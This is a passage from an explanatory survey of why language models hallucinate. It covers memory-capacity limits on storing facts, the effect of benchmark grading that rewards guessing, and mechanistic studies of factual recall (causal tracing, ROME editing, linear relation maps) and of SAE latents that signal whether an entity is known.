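The divergence is zero when facts and non-facts have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the scores that facts get become rarer among non-facts. If every fact scores 0.9, while a quarter of non-facts score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the divergence is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

Guo and Li prove that in the limit where facts become rare, a model needs at least $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ bits of memory per fact, and that the best possible design reaches this minimum. A search through random formulas shows why the memory needed matches $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. Suppose each scoring formula is generated without using the facts and gives a high score to a random quarter of all claims. About one formula in a million ($4^{10}$) would give high scores to all ten facts in a particular set. A builder could number the formulas, try them in order until one does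 this, and store only its number, which takes about 20 bits, or 2 bits per fact. The chosen formula would still give high scores to a quarter of the non-facts.

### Why false claims share the score of facts

The best score distributions depend on how errors are measured. Log-loss, the usual measure in training, is $-\ln x$ for a fact with score $x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$ for a non-fact, so it is large for confident mistakes. A false claim with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a score of 0.5. One might therefore expect a model with too little memory to give doubtful claims intermediate scores.

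Guo and Li prove that the best model gives every fact the same score, gives that score to a fraction $q$ of the non-facts too, and gives 0 to all other non-facts. The formula for the divergence sums only over scores that facts receive, so a non-fact saves memory only if it shares one of those scores. Any other nonzero score for a non-fact adds to the loss without saving memory, so 0 is a better choice.

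The memory cost of this arrangement is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact,}$$

so the memory alone determines $q$. With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is 1/1024. That may seem small, but facts are rare. If one claim in 1,000 is true, then 1,000 claims contain one fact, which the model accepts, and 999 non-facts, of which it accepts 0.98 on average. About half of the accepted claims are false. If one claim in a million is true, the model accepts almost a thousand false claims for every true one. No threshold can separate the two groups afterwards, because their scores are identical.

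The shared score depends on how heavily training weights the two kinds of error. If the average loss on facts has $w$ times the weight of the average loss on non-facts, the best shared score is $w/(w+q)$. With equal weights and $q = 1/1024$, this is 0.999. If the weights instead match a world with one fact per 999 non-facts, the score falls to 0.51, which is the fraction of accepted claims that are true. The memory limit causes some false claims to share a score with facts, but that score is high only if training also weights facts well above their actual frequency.

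A model could also simply accept or reject each claim, and it may then forget some facts. If it wrongly rejects a fraction $a$ of facts and wrongly accepts a fraction $b$ of non-facts, the minimum memory per fact is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With no forgetting, this reduces to $\log_2(1/b)$, the limit for Bloom-type filters that computer scientists have known since 1978. Accepting 1% of non-facts then takes 6.6 bits per fact. Allowing the model to forget 10% of the facts lowers this to 5.5 bits, whereas dropping a random tenth of the facts in advance would lower it only to 6.0. The most efficient design saves more because it can drop whichever facts are awkward to store.

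A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances only by making the model forget more facts. For a model with 5.5 bits per fact, lowering the share of non-facts it accepts from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of facts it forgets from 10% to about 35%. As $b$ approaches zero, the formula grows without limit for any model that still accepts some facts. In the limit of an endless supply of plausible claims, a model with finite memory can therefore avoid ever accepting a false one only by rejecting everything.

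### How close trained networks come to the limit

Guo and Li tested the prediction on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters to give high scores to these strings and low scores to all others. Storing the list exactly would take 58 bits per string. At two bits per parameter, the three networks have about 1.2, 2 and 4.4 bits per string. The theory predicts that, even with the best use of that memory, they would give roughly 45%, 25% and 5% of the other strings the same score as a stored one.

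The trained networks' scores spread out rather than forming the theorem's two-point pattern, especially when errors on the stored strings had little weight. But some unknown strings did receive high scores in the same range as the stored ones. To measure the distance from the theoretical optimum, Guo and Li compared the divergence between the two sets of scores with the smallest divergence that could give the same average losses. The networks' divergence was about 12% above that minimum.

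A second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained LoRA adapters on it to recognise 10,000 identifiers. Some adapters learned random 13-digit numbers, and others learned real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the adapters learn faster but brought them no closer to the limit.

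These adapters used only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, much less than the 2.00 bits that adapters reached on random sequences in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, though the models and tasks differ. The memory that a network devotes to a set of facts can therefore be far smaller than its parameter count suggests. According to Guo and Li, this is likely because common training methods discourage pure memorisation and because general patterns such as grammar, which reduce the training loss more, take up capacity first. They cite an experiment on 400,000 synthetic profiles in which a model with about 253 million parameters got only about 40% of the answers right for people who appeared four times in training, and otherwise produced fluent but false profiles.

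Raising the weight on facts also changed how much the small transformers stored. They accepted more true strings but also many more false ones, and the information per string fell. Guo and Li therefore suggest that training should emphasise rejecting false claims. Their networks learned from many false examples. Web text seldom comes with such examples, so training an ordinary language model on it does less to encourage this efficient use of memory.

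### When rules compete with facts for memory

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, add rules to the random associations, which they call atomic facts. Their setting therefore also includes facts that follow from atomic facts and a rule. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned the rule for grandmothers can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother.

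They prove that the information a model retains about its training data splits into three parts: the rules, the atomic facts, and a record of which facts happened to appear in training. The last part does nothing for accuracy about the world, and it contributes to the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. If the total is at most $C$ bits and the model accepts all $n$ atomic facts, then

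$$C_{\text{rules}} + C_{\text{record}} + n \log_2 \frac{1}{b} \le C,$$

where $b$ is again the share of false atomic claims that the model accepts, and the first two terms are the least memory that the rules and the record can take up. Suppose a model has a million bits for 100,000 atomic facts. With no rules to learn, it could bring $b$ down to 1/1024. If rules take up 300,000 of those bits, 7 bits per fact remain and $b$ is at least 1/128, eight times as high.

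Rules also save memory, since a model that has learned them doesn't have to store the facts that follow from them. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the balance between learning rules and storing facts depends on network size. They trained transformers on all the atomic facts of an artificial family-like graph and some of the implied facts. Small and medium-sized networks accepted the fewest false atomic claims when the training data had an intermediate share of implied facts, while larger networks were less sensitive to the mixture. Networks of a given size accepted more false claims as the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400, even though the numbers of training facts stayed the same.

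That increase may not come entirely from competition for memory. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, including implied facts absent from training. If the network failed to work out a single implied fact, that fact's score could lower the threshold enough for many false claims to pass. More rules would make such failures more likely, whether or not they displaced any atomic facts. Xu and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative and didn't measure the three parts of the memory separately.

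### How well the premises fit real questions

Few real facts are purely random, and a model can use patterns such as the cultural origin of a name to reject many false claims without storing anything about the individual. The theorem applies only to the uncertainty that remains after the model has used every such pattern. The ISBN test doesn't show how much these patterns help in practice, because Guo and Li gave the false numbers the same publisher prefixes as real ones, which removed the most obvious clue.

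Some questions also have few plausible answers. A birthday is one of about 365 dates, so storing a known person's birthday and rejecting every other date for that person takes 8.5 bits, less than 2 bits more than the 6.6 needed if the network may accept 1% of false claims. Unknown people are the harder case because there are far more possible people than dates. A network could save storage by checking the name first. Ten bits per person would let it reject all but 1 in 1,024 unknown names, along with every claim about those people's birthdays, employers and universities. This wouldn't help with a famous person whose details the model lacks, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy.

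Outside a closed world, some true claims are missing from the model's training data. The theory treats Guo and Li's model as correct to reject all of them. This is reasonable if a high score means that the model has stored the claim, but not if it means that the claim is true. A useful assistant also has to accept true claims that it can infer but was never trained on.

The theorem also assumes that somebody presents a claim and the model scores it. A model that answers a question chooses the claim itself, which can make errors more or less common. Suppose a model accepts 1 in 1,024 false claims at random and is asked for the birthday of someone it has never encountered. If it proposes one date and checks it, it will give a false answer about once in 1,000 times. If it searches all 365 dates for one it accepts, it will find a false one for about 30% of unknown people. The theorem limits the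 scores but doesn't determine how a language model uses them when it writes.

### Unseen facts and rewards for guessing

A separate argument, which assumes no limit on memory, explains false answers about facts that the training text covers too thinly to learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023) introduced it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and developed it with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The peer-reviewed version is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

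The argument turns a text generator into a classifier. Let $E$ be the set of plausible but false texts. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and it is tested on an equal mix of valid texts and randomly drawn false ones. Each false text it wrongly accepts adds $1/(2|E|)$ to its error rate, but the model generates that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Wrongly rejected valid texts also imply false output if the model is calibrated, meaning here that the texts above the cut-off have about the right total probability. The probability missing from the rejected valid texts must then have gone mostly to false ones. So if valid texts are few compared with false ones, the model generates false texts at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

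No classifier can tell the right birthday from a wrong one if the birthday was never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions in a text are the only mention of that person's birthday, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the text hasn't given yet. In the simplified setting of their theorem, a pretrained model should then answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly. It should rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

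This result depends on calibration. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to produce roughly calibrated models, and they say that later training that stops models from hallucinating should make them less calibrated in this sense.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false answers survive post-training because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

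Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

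Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument concerns facts that were missing or rare in the training text, so it would not apply in Guo and Li's closed world, where training covers everything. Guo and Li's argument concerns facts the model did see, and depends on memory being limited. A false answer about an obscure person could have either cause, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

The arguments also lead to different remedies. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This is compatible with the theorem, since a model that always abstains needs no memory for facts. But a model that abstains only when it lacks the answer needs memory to distinguish the claims it has stored from those it hasn't. Changing the penalty for errors can make a model with 5.5 bits per fact accept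 fewer false claims, but the model then forgets more true ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the model needs more memory for the facts or an external source to look them up in.

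## How language models recall an attribute of a known entity

The standard account of factual recall in pretrained language models dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based mostly on models that are old and small by current standards. It has the three steps sketched earlier. Early layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token. MLP layers then add facts about the subject at that position, including facts that aren't needed to complete the prompt. Later attention heads move the needed fact to the end of the prompt.

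### Joining the tokens of a name

The separate tokens of a name often reveal little about the person. For example, the sprinter Pietro Mennea's name consists of the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured how much the tokens in a subject's name reveal about the subject by themselves. They used the model's final matrix to turn a vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. When the vector was the average of the name's token embeddings, this share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 11.5% in GPT-J (6 billion).

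A 2023 Google DeepMind study tested how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete played baseball, basketball or American football, by removing parts of the network to see which ones it needed. For names of two tokens, the first two attention layers copy the first name's embedding to the position of the last name and add it to the vector there. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Removing the later attention layers from this part of the computation did not reduce accuracy much.

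They call the result a multi-token embedding because later layers can use it much like the embedding of a single token. They studied only athletes in detail but expect other entities to work the same way. They make no such prediction for questions that chain several facts together.

### Adding facts in the MLP layers

To find where a model turns a name into facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

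1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

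Meng and colleagues tested whether the restored vector helped only by carrying an undamaged name to later layers. They restored the vector but held the MLP layers at that position to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this pattern. The model's answer therefore depends on the middle MLP layers' processing of the name.

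Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers look up facts about the subject. They built on 2021 work by Mor Geva and three co-authors, who had described MLP layers as key-value memories. In that description, each neuron's key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value makes certain next tokens more likely. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole output matrix as one linear associative memory, in which a key is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

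Geva and colleagues then found that, at the last token of the subject, the share of top-scoring tokens related to the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL cut the share of related tokens by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

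Removing ten layers of either kind is a drastic change, but the difference between the two results suggests that the loss isn't just general damage. The vocabulary scores are less reliable evidence, especially in early layers, because the final matrix is meant for the last layer's output.

Studies differ on which MLP layers matter most. Meng and colleagues emphasised the middle layers, Geva and colleagues emphasised the early ones, and Google DeepMind reported that multi-token embeddings form in roughly the first 10–20% of layers. The studies used different models and methods, so their results don't identify one common location. But they all found that models retrieve much of their stored information about a subject at the subject's last token.

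### The search for readable neurons

Google DeepMind also tried to explain how the neurons in Pythia's five MLP layers look up an athlete's sport. The simplest possible explanation was the Michael Jordan neuron described earlier, which detects both names together and adds the sport directly.

To test whether the lookup happens in a single step, researchers compared each neuron's response to "Michael Jordan" with its responses to names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". This let them measure how much of the response depended on the combination of first and last name. In the neurons that contributed directly to the sport, the input to the activation function already depended on this combination. Earlier neurons must therefore have done some of the combining, so the lookup takes more than one step.

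A second possibility was that the first few MLP layers give each name an arbitrary vector, nearly perpendicular to all the others, and later layers use it to look up the sport. Arbitrary vectors carry no information about sports, so a probe trained on some athletes and tested on others should perform at chance in those layers. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily through them. This ruled out a clean division into two stages, though a mixture of the two processes remains possible.

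After a total of six to seven months of full-time work, the researchers had largely given up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron. They recommend treating the MLP layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the result. They acknowledge that the study covered only 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, so many different explanations could fit the data. Their failure to explain how these layers work internally doesn't undermine the evidence that the layers supply the sport.

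### Carrying the requested attribute to the end

Geva and colleagues traced the third step by blocking attention from the final position of the prompt to selected earlier tokens. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly, and they blocked attention across several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about what is being asked before it receives the answer from the subject.

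For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer matched the model's eventual answer. The figure for MLP layers at the final position was 31.3%. Before attention extracted it, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so attention selects the requested attribute from many others.

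Selecting the attribute depends on the earlier steps. When the researchers gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, from before the MLP layers had finished adding facts, the share of prompts where an attention layer's output matched the model's answer fell by up to half. However, almost a third of the prompts showed no match in any attention layer even without this change, so this account doesn't explain every answer.

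Some attention heads store facts, as MLP layers do, rather than only moving them. A head's value and output weights together form a matrix that turns one token's embedding into scores for other tokens. Among cases where attention delivered the answer, at least one head's matrix gave the answer one of the ten highest scores for a subject token in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers.

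### Adding up partial answers

In the athlete study, the heads that carried the sport to the final position did so even when the question asked for something else, so they can't be responsible for matching the answer to the question. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) instead explains factual recall through additive mechanisms, in which several contributions add up to the answer.

Suppose the name "Michael Jordan" adds 3 to the logits of "basketball", "Chicago" and "23", while the words "plays the sport of" add 3 to the logits of "basketball", "baseball" and "football". Only "basketball" receives both contributions, so its logit is 6 and the others' are 3. This makes "basketball" by far the most probable answer, whereas either contribution alone would have left it tied with two other words.

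This arrangement could also explain some false answers. If a name is unknown and contributes nothing, the question still raises the logits of all the sports. The model would then name a plausible sport with no information about the person, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed "Pickleball" for Michael Batkin.

Addition is compatible with the three-step account because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, but it makes individual experiments harder to interpret. If removing one head lowers the probability of "basketball", the head may have supplied only part of the answer, and if removing it has no effect, other contributions may have been enough.

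### Reading attributes with linear maps

Once the MLP layers have added facts to the subject's vector, a linear map can sometimes replace the rest of the computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they approximated the computation from the subject's vector $s$ in a middle layer to the final vector that determines the next token:

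$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in the subject's vector affect the final vector, averaged over eight example subjects. The constant $b$ comes from the same examples. The researchers set the multiplier $\beta$ above 1 because $W$ alone underestimated how much the final vector changes between subjects.

Faithfulness is the share of other subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Maps applied to the subject's original embedding did much worse, which is further evidence that the early layers add the necessary information.

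For the sports that athletes play, the map worked well from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed. When the prompt put the sport directly after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word. In the usual prompt, the word after the name is "plays", so the sport isn't needed to predict it.

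To test whether the model uses this linear structure, the researchers inverted the map to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They then inserted the changed vector into the model. Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.84) and was usually higher than faithfulness.

The maps can also reveal facts that a model has retrieved but fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the correct answer first only 2% of the time, but a map applied to the subject's vector produced the correct answer 54% of the time.

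The method failed on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reached more than 6% faithfulness on them. The method tended to do worst on relations whose answers were people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for one layer to encode them all linearly.

### Why some relations fit a linear map

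Part of the explanation is how often the model saw the facts in training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and their answers appeared together in the training text, then tested maps for 25 factual relations. In the open OLMo models, the average number of joint appearances correlated at 0.82 with the share of answers that the researchers could change by running the map in reverse. The correlations were weaker for appearances of the subject alone (0.66) and the answer alone (0.59).

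Maps became reliable, meaning more than 90% of such changes worked, once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in OLMo's training already had good maps at that point, so the amount of exposure to the facts mattered more than how far training had progressed.

These are averages over whole relations, so a model may still recall a fact that appears 900 times. Some relations had good maps below the threshold. Frequent facts are easier to recall in general, and Merullo and colleagues found that good maps and accurate recall tend to occur together.

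How prominent an attribute is for its subject also matters. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the linear-map test on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model. Faithfulness was 87.5% for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers then used the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap, to measure what each subject's vector makes the model likely to output. This measure used no information about the relation being tested.

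Across 28 relations, the score it gave to the model's answers correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation stayed between about 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people, was left out. This suggests that a relation fits a linear map largely because the subject's vector already represents the answer prominently. For example, a capital is one of the first things a model associates with a country, but few people are known for who their father was.

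Faithfulness can also be high because the answers are easy to match. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying any particular university. Relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, also scored higher than expected from the prominence of their answers.

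A map's failure is also limited evidence, because eight examples may be too few to find the right map. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on larger sets of facts and tested them on new subjects in pretrained models. They scored each probe by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always ranks the answer second scores 0.5. In the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. A linear method can therefore partly recover facts about companies, whether or not the model itself uses one.

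### Rewriting a fact in one layer

If an MLP layer stores a fact, changing its weights should change how the model recalls that fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory.

Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key $k_*$ is the average pattern of activity in the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over several different preceding texts. The researchers use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. They then change the weights so that the key produces this value:

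$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records how the keys of ordinary text vary and overlap, and including it keeps changes to other stored associations small. If keys varied equally in all directions, $C$ would have no effect. In that case, if the edited key and another key both had length 1 and their dot product was 0.1, the output for the other key would change by a tenth as much as the output for the edited key.

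Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they assembled for the test. The first two columns below give the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the share of cases in which the correct answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

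| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning often also changed the model's answers about similar subjects, while limiting the weight changes made recall of the new fact depend on how the prompt was worded. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects.

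Editing one fact with ROME also changes what the model writes about related facts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction, however. Changing the Space Needle's location to another city doesn't change the model's answer when asked for Seattle's famous landmark, so the model must store the link from landmark to city separately from the link from city to landmark.

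### Whether an edit shows where a fact was stored

Tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. If an edit works best where the fact is stored, the layers with strong tracing effects should also have been the best to edit.

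Tracing results had almost no relationship to editing success. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked.

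This result arose partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little other variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they replaced ROME with other editing methods.

They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the original fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. In the task closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer with noise added to the subject. Across all these tasks and editing methods, causal tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

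Their explanation is that information accumulates across layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. The original association may remain in the weights while a stronger one determines the answer. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but not that the layer originally stored the fact. The experiments with retrained embeddings described earlier have the same limitation.

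Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, citing evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. However, they also cite evidence that rearranging layers can badly damage a model, and they leave the question open.

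Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of MLP layers at the subject's last token, which is also the best token position for ROME edits on average. But their results undermine the claim that tracing can identify the best layer for editing a particular fact.

Later editing work doesn't always use tracing to choose a layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the regular form of ROME's weight change to identify which layer someone has edited. This locates the inserted association, which may be in a different place from the one the model learned in training.

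The broader account of recall has held up better than the claim about individual layers. Rohweder and colleagues say studies are converging on the view that models attach much of their factual knowledge to the subject before processing the relation. They also think a model can store facts in MLP weights and still fit the geometric account of recall, in the way suggested earlier.

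## The internal signal that an entity is known

A transformer gathers its stored facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, so activations there may also indicate whether it has any such facts. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found some SAE latents that are active at this position mostly on entities the model can describe, and others that are active mostly on entities it can't. Later studies have examined whether this kind of signal varies by degree and what it measures.

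### Finding latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Gemma 2 then completed sentences about their attributes, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". For players, the attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams. As described earlier, an entity counted as known if the model gave at least two correct answers and unknown if it gave none. Because all the entities came from Wikidata, the unknown ones were real but obscure.

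They next ran ready-made SAEs on the last token of every name, layer by layer. For each latent, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active, $f^{\text{known}}$, and the share of unknown ones, $f^{\text{unknown}}$. The separation score for unknown entities is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

and the score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that was active on 70% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.65.

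A latent could score highly on one type of entity for a trivial reason. For example, if obscure players came more often from one country, a latent for names from that country would seem to detect obscurity. The researchers therefore ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top known latent and the top unknown latent. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

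In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, showed a similar pattern. The signal appears early enough to affect recall, because the attention heads that move attributes to the end of the prompt are in later layers.

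The known latent is active on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown latent is active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". To test the latents on entities the models were unlikely to have seen, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Known latent active | Unknown latent active |
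|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The unknown latent was active much more often in all three models, but in Gemma 2 2B neither latent was active on at least 41% of the titles. Some of the known latent's activity may be correct, since a new song can share its title with an older one.

The latents might also just track how predictable the tokens are. "Jordan" is easy to guess after "Michael", while the pieces of an obscure name are hard. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on web text and found that the latents' activity had a correlation of at most 0.067 with the probability of the token. They considered this negligible, but when a latent is rarely active, even a small correlation can reflect a large difference in predictability. The known latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, a correlation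 of 0.067 would mean that those tokens were almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown latent's correlation in the same model was zero. Predictability could therefore explain part of the known latent's activity, but it explains the unknown latent poorly.

### Steering refusals and invented answers

The SAEs were trained on the base model, which only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues used directions from these SAEs to steer the chat version, which developers had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They asked it about 100 unknown entities, adding the chosen direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question. They then counted the refusals that cited a lack of information or access to data.

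Adding the unknown direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, whatever the type of entity, including questions about famous people. The model normally answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown direction added it replied that it couldn't provide personal details such as birthplaces. Adding the known direction had the opposite effect. The model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented person, but with the known direction added it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

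The known direction had a weaker effect. It reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Results were generally less pronounced in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave the birthplace of the basketball player Leo Barnhorst as Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 900 its answers began with stray characters. The main experiment used strengths between 400 and 550.

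Steering with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream may put the model in an unnatural state. A second experiment avoids that problem by removing the unknown direction $d$ instead of adding it. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream,

$$W' = W - W d\,d^{\top},$$

so that no layer could write anything along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses, although removing $d$ could also damage other features that overlap with it.

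The directions affect recall as well as refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 extract attributes for all four types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to a name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and steering with the known direction increased it for unknown ones.

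Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of random latents against which the difference was statistically significant:

| Model | Known direction raises attention | Unknown direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
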